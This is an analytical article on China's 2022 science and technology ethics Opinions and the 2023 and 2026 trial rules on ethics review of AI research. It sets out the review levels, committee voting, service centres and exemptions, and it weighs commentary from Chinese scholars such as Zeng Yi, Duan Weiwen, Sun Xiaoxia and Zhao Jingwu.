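# Chinese scholars on the 2022 science and technology ethics Opinions and the ethics review of AI

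## The 2022 Opinions, the rules that followed and the scholars who discuss them

In March 2022, the general offices of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the Opinions), a policy document on how the country should keep research ethical. The Opinions rely mainly on ethics review. Before a project starts, an ethics committee at the university, company or hospital running it examines the plan, weighs the risks to people, animals and society, and approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it. Medicine and the life sciences already had this kind of review, but AI research had no settled system for it. The Opinions listed AI alongside those two fields as an area where institutions must have an ethics committee.

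Two sets of trial rules have since set out procedures for applying the Opinions, one for all of science in 2023 and one for AI alone in 2026. Philosophers, lawyers, policy scholars and AI researchers in China have written about these texts and about AI governance more widely. Most of these writers accept the Opinions and argue over how to carry them out.

### From ministry draft to Party approval

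The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote the first public draft, which its department for supervision and research integrity posted for comment on 28 July 2021. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) provides an English version, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025).

The Central Comprehensively Deepening Reform Commission (the Deepening Reform Commission), the Party body that passes major reform plans, approved the Opinions at its 23rd meeting on 17 December 2021, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十三次会议强调*, 2021). Xi Jinping headed the Commission, with Li Keqiang, Wang Huning and Han Zheng as deputies, according to the meeting report that the insurer CPIC (2021) reposted. The other four items on the agenda were a unified national market, government supervision, world-class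 universities and private pensions. Xi told the meeting that scientific work must observe ethical norms, and listed the same five principles that appear in the published Opinions.

At that meeting the document still had the draft's title, "Guiding Opinions". Wang (王, 2024) reports the same meeting and title in *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*, an article on the ethics of biotechnology. The final text, which Xinhua published on 20 March 2022, dropped the word "Guiding". CSET's translation notes treat this as a loss of authority, but that reading is open to doubt, since the issuers now ranked far above a ministry department and several duties had become stricter. The draft required committee approval only for work with high ethical risks to humans or laboratory animals, whereas the Opinions require it for any work involving either. The draft also proposed to "explore" a public register of projects with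 major ethical risks, while the Opinions require filing (registration with an authority) for every high-risk activity and add expert re-examination, a second review that the government organises after the committee's.

Other edits softened the draft. The July 2021 version allowed authorities to bar an offending researcher permanently, but under the Opinions a ban lasts "for a certain period" and covers government-funded work. Ethics teaching for students was "compulsory" in the draft and became "an important part" of their education in the Opinions.

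### What the Opinions require

The opening section commits the country to "unifying innovation promotion and risk prevention", in the wording of CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The same section names self-reliance in science and technology as a goal, so the drafters did not conceive of ethics review as a brake on research. Five governance requirements follow:

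- **Ethics first.** Institutions should deal with risks at the source and build ethical requirements into the whole course of research and development.
- **Compliance with laws and regulations.** Governance should rest on law, and the state should speed up legislation. The July 2021 draft had no such requirement.
- **Agile governance.** Authorities should track emerging risks and revise methods and norms as technology changes, which in practice means making rules quickly and in small steps.
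- **Grounding in national conditions.** The system should fit China's stage of scientific development and its society and culture.
- **Open cooperation.** China should work with other countries and take part in the global governance of research ethics.

The requirements set out how officials should govern, while the five ethical principles apply to the research itself. Research should advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks rationally, and remain open and transparent. The second principle, respect for the right to life, also covers mental health, dignity and privacy, as well as participants' right to know what the research involves and to choose whether to take part.

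Institutions are the first to bear responsibility for ethics review. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies should set up ethics committees according to their circumstances and let them work independently. Some institutions must have a committee. In CSET's English translation of the Opinions, this duty covers institutions that work in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI, "or" whose research involves ethically sensitive areas. In the Chinese text of the 2023 rules, an institution in one of these fields must have a committee only if its research involves a sensitive area. An AI company with no sensitive research would therefore need a committee under the translated Opinions but not under the 2023 rules. The difference may come only from the translation, and neither text defines a sensitive area.

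An institution that cannot form a committee must commission another institution's committee. Researchers who break the rules may have to stop their work, return funding or give up honours, and Party members among them also face Party discipline.

### The 2023 Measures and the 2026 AI Measures

The trial Measures for science and technology ethics review (the 2023 Measures) set out a procedure for applying the Opinions in all fields. Ten bodies signed them, including the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the science commission of the Central Military Commission. The ministry dated its notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), 7 September 2023 and published it on 8 October. The rules took effect on 1 December. Article 1 cites the Opinions as a basis, and Article 3 repeats both the aim of uniting innovation with risk prevention and the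 five principles. The Measures add practical rules on the contents of an application, the two-thirds vote a committee needs and the criteria for judging data and algorithms, as well as a list of projects that must go to expert re-examination.

The trial Measures for AI ethics review and services (the 2026 AI Measures) adapt that procedure to AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued them with nine other agencies. Article 1 cites both the Opinions and the 2023 Measures, according to the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Article 3 keeps the five principles and adds two: protecting privacy and security, and ensuring that AI stays controllable and trustworthy. A new chapter promotes standards, tools and training. The rules also provide for service centres, outside bodies that can review projects for institutions without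 a capable committee.

Accounts of the publication date differ by a day. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from the European standardisation project SESEC, and GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* both give 2 April 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), carried on the Chinese government's website, gives the official date of the ministry's announcement as Friday 3 April. The reprint by the Institute of Physics, CAS dates the document itself to 20 March 2026, exactly four years after the Opinions.

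Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, described the new rules to Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, as an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in the provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). In late August it was still organising trials of review and services in several cities, according to *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (姜, 2026), a report from a government press conference. Because practice is at an early stage, scholars comment far more on the design of the 2026 AI Measures than on their results.

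### The scholars and their official posts

Five scholars recur in the discussion. Zeng Yi is an AI researcher at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directs a centre for AI ethics and governance. His work ranges from brain-inspired neural networks to harmony between humans and machines, an idea drawn from Chinese philosophy. Xue Lan, of Tsinghua University, studies science and technology policy. Liang Zheng, also at Tsinghua, is a professor of public policy and management, and Zhao Jingwu is a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing. Duan Weiwen is a philosopher of science and technology with a first degree in physics. *Weiwen Duan*, the Berggruen Institute's profile from his 2020–21 fellowship, described him as head of the department for that subject at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

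Zeng and Xue have also advised the government. Xue chaired the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which drafted the science ministry's 2019 principles for "responsible AI" (Zhu, 2022, *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*). Zeng sat on the same committee. Duan was a deputy chairman of the Committee of Big Data Experts of China, though his profile does not describe it as part of the government. Zeng's employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both the 2023 Measures and the 2026 AI Measures, and Duan's academy signed the 2023 Measures.

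Praise for the rules from such writers is therefore weaker evidence than criticism. Zeng's article on the Opinions contains both. It appeared in *China Science Daily* on 22 March 2022, two days after the Opinions, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published it in English as *Deep Coordination among Development, Ethics, and Governance of Science and Technology* (2022). Zeng credits the Opinions with "great strategic significance". He also writes that AI research had no clear system of review at its different levels, calls this inappropriate, and sees much room for improvement in users' right to know and to choose when AI applications handle personal data. At least in the English version, he mistakenly praises the Opinions for making ethics education compulsory, which was the wording of the July draft.

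The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, examined the limits of such criticism in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), published nine months before the Opinions. The report describes a debate with many participants, including companies, universities and the public, that takes place "within the strict limits of the party-state's goals and interests". According to MERICS, the party-state ranks national security and social stability above individual rights, and concern for AI ethics exists alongside the use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. MERICS credits the scholars with a sincere wish to make AI beneficial and cites Duan's case for public participation and oversight, but leaves open how much the scholars influence policy.

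### Chinese writing on AI ethics before and after March 2022

Zhu, at the University of Turku in Finland, provides some numbers to support that judgement in a literature review. Zhu searched the main Chinese journal database for articles on "AI ethics" from 2011 to 2020, kept only those from journals in China's leading social-science index, and coded the 262 that were relevant. Nearly all the search results dated from 2019 and 2020, so the review covers a young literature. It misses articles that discuss AI "governance" without using the word "ethics".

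Privacy was the most common concern, raised in 99 articles, ahead of equality in 95 and threats to human agency in 88. Zhu found that scholars abroad had largely the same concerns. Of the 166 articles that proposed remedies, 73 called for structural reform, a category that includes ethics review committees and the auditing of algorithms, 69 called for legislation, and only 52 called for more ethical principles. Many Chinese scholars were thus asking for binding rules and review bodies before the Opinions were issued, which helps to explain why later commentators have seldom questioned the need for them. Zhu leaves open whether these calls influenced the policy.

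The examples in these articles came mostly from abroad. Google appeared in 41 articles and Facebook in 32, compared with eight for ByteDance and five for Baidu. The articles contained very little on government uses such as facial recognition for surveillance. Zhu suggests that authors may have avoided domestic controversy, or that journals may have filtered it out, but tests neither explanation. Fame explains part of the pattern, since the most popular single case was AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program. But it hardly explains the near absence of surveillance, which would be expected if MERICS is right about the limits. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the natural or technical sciences.

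The Opinions led to meetings among philosophers of science and technology, whose field Chinese universities traditionally call the dialectics of nature. An editor's note printed with 王 and 高 (2022), *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神*, lists four, all held by branches of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature. The society's committee on engineering and social development ran two forums on the present and future of ethics education, one with Northwestern Polytechnical University on 31 March 2022 and one with Beihang University on 14 May. An online seminar on 15 July covered how to design and teach courses in the governance of research ethics. The last meeting, on 3 September, was about the ethical governance of major technological risks.

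So three of the four were about teaching. The journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* printed a selection of the papers that November. In one of them, 王 and 高, two scholars of Marxism at Beijing Normal University, trace the harms of modern technology to the pursuit of novelty for its own sake, capital's search for profit and rivalry between states. They look for a cure in the Confucian and Daoist idea that human beings should assist nature's own processes. They want strong measures to restrain high-risk research, including work on intelligent technology and gene editing. They do not discuss the Opinions in the article itself, or who should decide which projects are too risky.

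## Which AI work should be reviewed, and how strictly

In his article on the Opinions, Zeng Yi observes that ethical practice is far more mature in some disciplines than in others, and that AI lags behind. He therefore says that research institutions, and the bodies that manage them at every level, should consider setting up ethics committees "as soon as possible". These committees would review and supervise only high-risk areas of application.

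Zeng thinks the field of AI can learn from the life sciences, but only up to a point, because fields differ greatly in their ethical problems and in the governance that suits them. For example, he writes that it is "debatable" whether research and development in low-risk areas of AI needs full review "at this stage", and that China could explore a filing system instead. Under such a system, a laboratory would not need a committee's approval. Zeng does not specify which areas count as low-risk, who would receive the filings, or what should happen if a filed project turned out to be dangerous.

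The Opinions leave room for this idea. In CSET's translation, scientific work in general needs an ethical risk assessment "or" a review, so an AI project that involves no people or laboratory animals could go ahead with only an assessment. But the Opinions use filing as an extra check on high-risk work, whereas Zeng would use it in place of review for low-risk work.

Under Article 2 of the 2023 Measures, which set general rules, using personal data counts as research involving people, so many AI projects need review however harmless they are. The article also covers work that involves neither people nor animals but may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

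### Levels of review in the 2026 AI Measures

The 2026 AI Measures require ethics review for only some AI work, and the strictness of that review varies. According to the translation by Geopolitechs, Article 2 covers AI research, development and other activities that "may pose ethical risks or challenges" to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It also covers any other work for which existing law requires an AI ethics review.

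| Level | Which work | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified review | Projects no riskier than daily life; minor changes to an approved plan; follow-up checks on projects without major changes | The chair of the ethics committee picks two or more members to review it |
| General review | Other work within Article 2 | At least five members meet; follow-up checks come at least every 12 months as a rule |
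| Expert re-examination | Three listed categories | A government-organised expert group checks the first review; follow-up checks come at least every six months as a rule |

The committee or service centre chooses between simplified and general review based on how likely and how serious the ethical risks are. A project moves from simplified to general review if a reviewer objects, has doubts or disagrees with a colleague. The applicant has to submit the same papers for both: a project plan that explains the algorithms and data sources, a risk assessment with an emergency plan, and a written promise to follow ethical rules. Both also have a 30-day limit, which the committee can extend for complex cases. Simplified review therefore saves more work for the committee than for the researcher. Zeng's filing system would probably be less work for both.

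Article 19 allows simplified review of a minor change if it does not increase the project's "risk-benefit ratio". A minor change that raises risk by 10% and expected benefit by 20% lowers the ratio, so it qualifies even though it makes the project more dangerous. The only limit on the added risk is that the change must be minor.

The strictest treatment applies to the development of:

- systems integrating humans and machines that have a significant effect on behaviour, emotions, and life and health;
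- algorithms, applications and systems able to influence public opinion, mobilise society and shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The list gives no measure of a "significant" effect or a "highly autonomous" system, and sets no minimum number of users. A general-purpose chatbot that can write political arguments might belong in the second category. When the industry ministry launched its pilot programme in May 2026, Xinhua named emotional dependence among the risks that had made the programme necessary, but it is also unclear whether an ordinary companion chatbot "integrates" human and machine.

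Article 26 can exempt some AI activities from the second review, expert re-examination. Some activities already need registration, filing or official approval under the rules on algorithmic recommendation, generative AI and "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-made or AI-altered media. If those procedures also check compliance with ethics requirements, expert re-examination "may no longer be required". The first review by a committee or service centre remains compulsory. Geopolitechs' commentary calls expert re-examination mandatory for high-risk projects, overlooking this exemption in its own translation.

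The exemption could be large, because recommendation algorithms and generative AI are the technologies most likely to sway public opinion, so systems in the second category are also the most likely to have another approval to rely on. Article 26 also does not specify when that approval must take place. The re-examination list covers development, while the other procedures, judging by their names, mostly concern services for users. If a company can skip re-examination because it will have to register its service later, a check at launch replaces one that should have come before the project began.

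Most of this was already in the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), the draft that the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies put out for comment in August 2025, including nearly the same risk test, conditions for simplified review and exemption. The draft asked applicants to assess the risks of "misuse, and abuse" as well as intended use, while the final text mentions only the "expected application", which makes the rules weaker, at least in the English translations. For a system that can sway opinion, misuse may well be a greater danger than intended use.

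The 2026 AI Measures resemble Zeng's proposal in matching the strictness of review to risk and in sparing low-risk work the full procedure, but they do not adopt his filing system. Registration on the national ethics platform is for committees, service centres and projects on the re-examination list, so filing still applies to the riskiest work, as in the Opinions. The resemblance does not show that Zeng influenced the drafters, since both could have started from the Opinions, which called for a list of high-risk activities and a second, expert review. Other scholars also wanted a narrower system. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, Zhao Jingwu (2025) proposes that review committees be compulsory only in sensitive fields.

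### Duan Weiwen on structural risk

All these levels require a committee to judge a project's risk from its plan, which Duan Weiwen's account of risk suggests will often be difficult. *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (Duan, 2025) covers advanced research in general, with the life sciences and AI as its main examples. Duan calls the ethical risks of such research structural because new technology transforms the "sociotechnical system", meaning the technology together with the people and institutions around it.

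A program that screens job applications might be slightly unfair to one group. If one employer uses it, the rejected applicants can go elsewhere, but if most employers use it, the same people lose out repeatedly. A committee reviewing one employer's project would see only the small risk. Structural change also causes a problem for simplified review, which uses the routine risks of daily life as its benchmark. As AI changes daily life, those risks change too, and a project that once needed five reviewers could later pass with two.

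Duan also takes an unusual view of risk perception, treating both it and ethical norms as "provisional working assumptions" that the groups concerned keep updating together. He argues that because perception is malleable, it "both shapes and enlarges the space for innovation". This probably means that a society able to revise its view of a risk does not have to choose between a permanent ban and no rules. Research that looks too dangerous today may become acceptable once people understand it better, and engineers can work on solving a danger that someone spots early.

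The argument works only if people can revise their views in both directions. Developers have an interest in persuading the public that a risk is small, and the Opinions do little to guard against this. When public perceptions of a technology cause ethical difficulties, the Opinions tell institutions and researchers to "guide the public to view such matters scientifically", in CSET's translation. That wording implies that experts should correct the public, whereas Duan describes the relevant groups revising their assumptions together and wants governance to be open.

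Duan makes five proposals: define ethical boundaries for scientific inquiry, set suitable ethical and legal thresholds, develop open and comprehensive governance, improve public understanding of research ethics, and uphold proportionality. Thresholds would fill a gap in the re-examination list, which describes what a system can do but not how much of that capability is too much. Proportionality, the principle that a restriction should be no heavier than its purpose justifies, would keep the thresholds from applying to harmless work. The abstract gives no figures for the thresholds and does not specify who should draw the boundaries.

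### Does ethics review hold back innovation?

A week after the 2026 AI Measures were published, the state-run China Daily described ethical oversight as "not a constraint on innovation" but a safeguard for it (*Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good*, 2026). The newspaper argues that development, security and governance should strengthen one another. It expects new support services, such as risk monitoring, testing and certification, to lower the cost of compliance, especially for small and medium-sized firms. It gives no figures, and the pilot programme had not yet begun when the article appeared.

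The industry ministry was more open about the burden of review. Its science and technology department published an official explanation of the rules on the same day, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), which presents the Article 26 exemption as an effective way to reduce the compliance burden on companies. This implies that review does constrain them to some extent. China Daily could still be right that review is worth the burden, since an early check may prevent an expensive failure later, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

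Sun Xiaoxia, who heads a research institute on digital law at Zhejiang University, warns more sharply against excessive regulation. In *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2026, Sun (2026) argues that "risk anxiety" should not dominate the country's future AI law. The article does not discuss the Opinions or the 2026 AI Measures.

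Sun thinks that people who demand early, strict and comprehensive regulation often misjudge probability by imagining that bias, job losses, privacy leaks, unclear liability and superintelligence will all arrive together. Several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is to occur. This is correct, but it doesn't show that such regulation is a mistake, because a legislator can prepare for all five risks without believing that they will occur together. If five independent risks each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that all five occur is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 41%.

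Sun bases the article's main argument on the two characters in the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng*. *Neng* is the capacity to act, which includes recognising, generating and controlling things. *Zhi* is judgement, which includes reasoning, explaining and correcting one's own errors. Many AI systems have plenty of *neng* and little *zhi*, and Sun attributes much of the danger to this mismatch. How much the mismatch matters depends on a third element, *shi*, the task people use the system for. A highly autonomous model that cannot explain itself may do limited harm in a game and serious harm in a hospital. A weaker system with clear limits and good explanations could be acceptable even in medicine or the courts.

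For this reason, Sun finds the European Union's AI Act of 2024 too focused on the area of use and the consequences for fundamental rights. Sun argues that classifying AI this way can lead to too much regulation of immature systems and too little of highly autonomous ones. Sun would also classify systems by the maturity of their capacities, using four stages that run from weak action and weak judgement to a combination of both. Sun adapted the stages from a model of how people acquire skills and admits that the comparison is only an analogy. The stages would be hard to turn into a legal test because, as Sun also acknowledges, researchers disagree about when a machine has real judgement. The law would have to rely on outward signs, such as whether experts can explain and audit the system's decisions.

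In practice, Sun's advice is close to the 2026 AI Measures. Sun recommends encouraging low-risk uses and giving them room for experiment, while setting stricter requirements for testing, auditing, explanation and supervision of high-risk uses. Sun bases this on proportionality and, unlike Duan's abstract, spells out the legal test: a measure must help to achieve its purpose, do the least harm necessary and keep its burdens in balance with its benefits.

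### What should give way in a conflict

The Opinions mostly avoid ranking innovation against risk control. Even the explanation of "ethics first" refers to coordinated development and positive interaction between science and ethics. The clearest ranking is in the passage on punishing violations, which forbids any activity that endangers social, public, biological or ecological security, harms life, health or dignity, or infringes participants' right to know and to choose. Research that does any of these things must stop, whatever its benefits. Liang Zheng, who favours step-by-step regulation, would also set red lines.

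The ban settles only clear cases. The principles earlier in the Opinions are softer, saying that researchers should avoid harm "to the greatest extent possible" and "strive to avoid" risks. Neither the ban nor the principles settle whether a project with a small or unknown chance of harm may go ahead. Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures leaves such cases to the reviewers, who must decide whether the risks are reasonable relative to the benefits. It provides no weights for the two, so two careful committees could reach opposite decisions on the same plan.

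Zeng writes that ethics must make clear what scientists should and should not do. In his article, a project's risk determines how closely a committee reviews it, but he does not explain what the committee should decide if a valuable project is also dangerous. Duan's boundaries for scientific inquiry imply that some research should not be done, and his proportionality principle implies that some restrictions should not be imposed, but his abstract has no rule for deciding when to restrict research and when to allow it. China Daily treats the two aims as compatible, so it does not need such a rule.

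Sun comes closest to an answer, with a different order of priorities for each field:

- In the courts and education, value judgements and human leadership come before efficiency.
- In medicine, driving and military uses, both capacity and judgement must meet safety standards before anyone uses the system.
- In finance and public governance, protection against discrimination, auditing and fair procedure come before efficiency.
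- In media and industry, efficiency may come first, as long as the system respects copyright, authenticity and the protection of workers.

Under the scheme, a regulator at least knows what to sacrifice, but some systems belong to more than one field. An algorithm that ranks political news is a media product, so efficiency could come first. It can also affect public governance, where fairness should come first. Sun does not explain which rule would take priority.

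### A research tool and a news algorithm

Two imaginary projects show how much these details matter. In one, a university laboratory writes a program that sorts published papers on battery materials by topic. In the other, a company develops an algorithm that chooses political news for millions of people.

The sorting program poses no obvious risk to dignity, public order, health or the environment, so it would probably fall outside the 2026 AI Measures and need neither review nor filing. This is even lighter treatment than Zeng suggested for low-risk work. If the laboratory improved the program with records of what individual library users have read, the 2023 Measures would apply because those records are personal data. Article 35 of the 2026 AI Measures keeps the older rules in force for matters that the new ones do not cover. The project would need a review, though two committee members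 could probably handle it under the simplified procedure if the laboratory protected the records well.

The news algorithm clearly falls within Article 2, because it could affect public order. At least five committee members would meet to examine, among other things, whether the company had guarded against bias, disclosed how the algorithm works and given users some control over it. The company would then apply for expert re-examination, because the algorithm can influence public opinion. The experts would have another 30 days to check whether the first decision followed the rules and was reasonable. After approval, the committee would recheck the project at least every six months.

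The company might avoid the second review under Article 26 if its algorithm already had to go through a filing procedure that covered ethics. A university that built the same algorithm only for research, without offering it to anyone, might not be subject to one. The university's prototype would then need expert re-examination, while the commercial version, with millions of users, would not. Whether this makes sense depends on how thoroughly the other regulator examines ethics, and Article 26 sets no minimum standard for that.

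The committee would still have to weigh the news algorithm's benefits against its risks. A system that holds people's attention well could spread flood warnings and rumours equally quickly. Sun's priorities for media would allow the company to pursue efficiency as long as the news was authentic. The Opinions would forbid the project if it endangered social security. They do not define that term, which could cover both panic over a false rumour and anger over a true report.

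## Whether review committees can do the work

The 2026 AI Measures leave the hard judgements to reviewers, so much depends on who they are. For most projects, they are largely the applicant's colleagues, and outsiders make or check the decision only in some cases.

### The institution's own committee

The 2026 AI Measures take most of their rules on committees from the 2023 Measures, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). A committee needs at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include specialists in the relevant science, people trained in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and members from other institutions. An AI committee also needs experts in AI technology and its applications.

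The institution must provide staff, offices and money, and take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently. Members with a conflict of interest must step aside, and anyone who obstructs a review can face penalties. But the rules set no minimum share of outside members, so nearly all the reviewers could be employees of the company whose product they are judging. An applicant can appeal a decision to the committee that made it. People whom an approved project might harm cannot appeal, though anyone may report a suspected violation.

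A general review needs five members present and a two-thirds majority of those attending, so four votes can approve a project. Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) point out in *Interpretation and implementation reflection on the Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Review* that the separate rules for medical and life-science research require votes from more than half of the whole committee. On a committee of 15, that means at least eight votes. Zhou and colleagues think the lower threshold suits small institutions and new committees outside medicine. It also lets four members approve a risky project on behalf of a large committee. Rejecting a project takes a two-thirds majority as well, so three members out of five cannot reject one.

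An institution must register a committee's members, charter and working rules on a national platform within 30 days of forming it, and report by 31 March each year on the committee's work in the previous year. Officials should therefore be able to count the committees, but neither the science ministry nor the industry ministry appears to have published a total. Reviewed AI projects would be harder to count, because institutions register individual projects only if they are on the re-examination list. No official figure for reviewed AI projects seems to be public either, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how many AI companies have complied.

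### How Article 9 changed

MIIT's August 2025 draft required institutions to set up an AI ethics committee only if they were "units that have the conditions", a phrase the legal scholar Zhu Yue (2025) of Tongji University quotes in *人工智能时代的科技伦理*. The draft did not define the conditions. They probably meant money, staff and expertise, so an institution could have avoided the duty by claiming to lack them.

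The final Article 9 drops the phrase. Institutions must now set up committees "in accordance with the relevant requirements of Article 4" of the 2023 Measures, which makes a committee compulsory for AI work only if the research involves an ethically sensitive area. The draft made the duty depend on what the institution could manage. A rich company with harmless products would have needed a committee under the draft but can now choose, while a small start-up doing sensitive work might have been exempt and now has to form one. Geopolitechs summarises the final rule as a duty on all universities, research institutions and companies that develop AI, omitting the condition in Article 4.

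The start-up's duty to establish a committee may be weaker in practice. Under Article 12, projects go to a service centre if the institution "has not established a Committee", whether or not it should have one. A company that ignored the duty could still get its projects reviewed, although it might face the general penalties for breaking the rules.

Zhu Yue welcomed the draft because committees that advise, train and supervise staff would build ethics into how an organisation works. The article contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which has no ethics review and puts law ahead of ethical principles. In China, ethics and law are supposed to reinforce each other.

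### Service centres and the second review

The 2023 Measures required an institution without a capable committee to commission another institution's committee, and only proposed to "explore" specialised review centres. The 2026 AI Measures let local authorities and ministries set up service centres at existing institutions. The centres must employ full-time staff able to carry out reviews, and they answer to the government. A small firm would no longer have to find seven suitable people for a committee. Staff at a busy centre could also gain experience that a committee with two AI projects a year would not.

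The final text also removed one conflict of interest. The draft allowed authorities to entrust expert re-examination to the same service centre that had done the first review, so a centre might have checked its own decision. The final Article 11 forbids a centre to do both for the same project. But centres also sell or give advice, and Article 11 does not stop one from helping a company write its risk assessment and then approving the project. The company is also the one that commissions the centre, so a strict centre could lose work to a lenient one.

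For projects on the re-examination list, a provincial authority or a ministry assembles a panel of at least five respected specialists in the field, with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Panel members may not re-examine projects that their own committees reviewed, and two-thirds of the panel must agree. The original committee or service centre then makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. It can hardly overrule a refusal, since the 2023 Measures penalise anyone who starts a listed project that has not passed both reviews.

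Zhou and colleagues see an earlier problem in how authorities will find the listed projects. They consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report these projects themselves, because some will evade review and others will report late or forget. Under the 2023 Measures, the institution's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list. A careless committee can therefore keep a dangerous project from the better-qualified panel by misclassifying it.

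Zhou and colleagues expect that panels may also differ in strictness because China has little experience with such reviews. They want tougher rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest for projects that could bring large rewards. Sichuan's science department has asked institutions to nominate experts with a senior title or a doctorate, preferably with some training or experience in ethics review. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had begun similar work by 2024.

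### Zhao Jingwu's case against review as a formality

Zhao Jingwu's 2025 paper came out before the AI rules and deals with the earlier system. Zhao argues that ethics review in China has become a formality, that some of it exists only on paper, and that it therefore does little to control the ethical risks of AI.

The paper traces this failure to confusion over what review is for. Because the system has no clear function, its scope, standards and procedures are vague. The legal nature of a review committee is also unclear. Zhao adds that there is no agreement on how law could strengthen the "weak constraint" of ethics review, and leaves open whether legal liability would help.

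The penalties in the 2023 Measures give some grounds for that doubt. They cover fraud, projects that start without approval or exceed it, and committee members who show favouritism or neglect their duties. A committee that meets, completes the forms and asks no difficult questions would be hard to punish under any of these headings.

Zhao argues that ethics review should judge whether an innovation is reasonable. The review rests on social norms that are not legally binding, so its result is an ethical judgement. In AI, this judgement mainly concerns how people will use the technology. For example, a security assessment might find that a school's proposed cameras for reading pupils' emotions are accurate and well protected against hackers, but an ethics committee might still find it unreasonable to watch children in this way. Early review could catch such a use before it damaged anyone's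 dignity. Zhao also wants better feedback after a review, with applicants correcting the faults it finds.

Several changes to the system follow from this view:

- China should distinguish an ethics committee from an ethics *review* committee. The 2023 Measures treat them as one body, which gives advice and training and also approves projects.
- Only institutions working in sensitive fields should have to form a review committee.
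- Authorities should use the results of ethics review together with those of security risk assessment when they decide how to regulate a project.
- Review should apply to new ways of using AI, to projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and to the work of technology companies with "gatekeeper" status, which probably means dominant platforms.

Requiring committees only in sensitive fields would not fix weak review by itself. Article 4 of the 2023 Measures already sets much the same limit, and had been in force for about a year when Zhao's paper appeared. Having fewer compulsory committees might help a little, because each could have more ethics specialists, whom Zhou and colleagues report are in short supply. But they blame rubber-stamping largely on grant application deadlines, which are so tight that committees approve the paperwork without examining it. Committees in sensitive fields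 have to meet the same deadlines. Some projects get no proper review even after they win funding.

Combining ethics findings with security assessments is more promising, because a company will take a finding more seriously if regulators act on it. But the company would also have a stronger reason to want a mild finding from its own committee, so the committee would need more independence than the current rules guarantee.

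Zhao's plan also would not necessarily narrow review itself. "New ways of using AI" is a broad category, and many of the institutions behind such uses would have no review committee, so somebody else would have to examine their projects. The service centres created in 2026 could do so. Without them, nobody would be available to carry out the reviews the plan requires.

### Responsibility and training

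Several writers doubt that institutions are ready for the responsibility the Opinions give them. Ge Haitao and An Hongxuan (2022), in *Review and prospect of the construction of governance system*, identify three weak points: carrying out policy, getting institutions to accept responsibility, and researchers' knowledge of ethics. Both work at a research academy in Beijing. They draw on studies by the China Association for Science and Technology, but their summary contains no survey figures. They want government, institutions and others to share responsibility.

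According to Zhou and colleagues, hospitals have the most mature committees, though private and smaller hospitals often lag behind. Universities have concentrated on their medical schools. Most small or secret research institutes have no committee, and at most companies in AI, big data and synthetic biology, ethics review is "almost blank". Some institutions know they need a committee but deliberately avoid forming one.

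It is hard to say how reliable this picture is. The article cites a survey of 11 provinces, regions and cities to support the charge that institutions value speed over quality, and first reviews over later checks, but it gives none of the survey's numbers and no figures for AI companies. It appeared in a medical ethics journal about five months after the 2023 Measures took effect, so AI companies may have made progress since. Zhou and colleagues proposed regional committees for institutions too small to run their own, an idea similar to the later service centres.

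Three articles appeared in 2023 in the journal of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a major research funder. In *The Basic Constitution and Practice Consideration of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*, Cao Xiuying, Wang Xing and Lyu Dong (2023), two of whom work for the foundation, suggest dividing oversight among the organisations behind a project. The funder would examine the grant application and the results. The body that supplies facilities, animals or patients would check how researchers use them, and the employer would cover the rest. In a medical AI project, a hospital providing patient records could notice a misuse that the developer's committee had missed. However, each organisation might assume that another has looked closely.

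Cao and colleagues also complain that most earlier Chinese rules on research ethics had no penalties. They cite the 2018 scandal over gene-edited babies and argue that unclear liability neither restrains researchers nor protects them. The 2023 Measures, issued a few months after the article, did include penalties.

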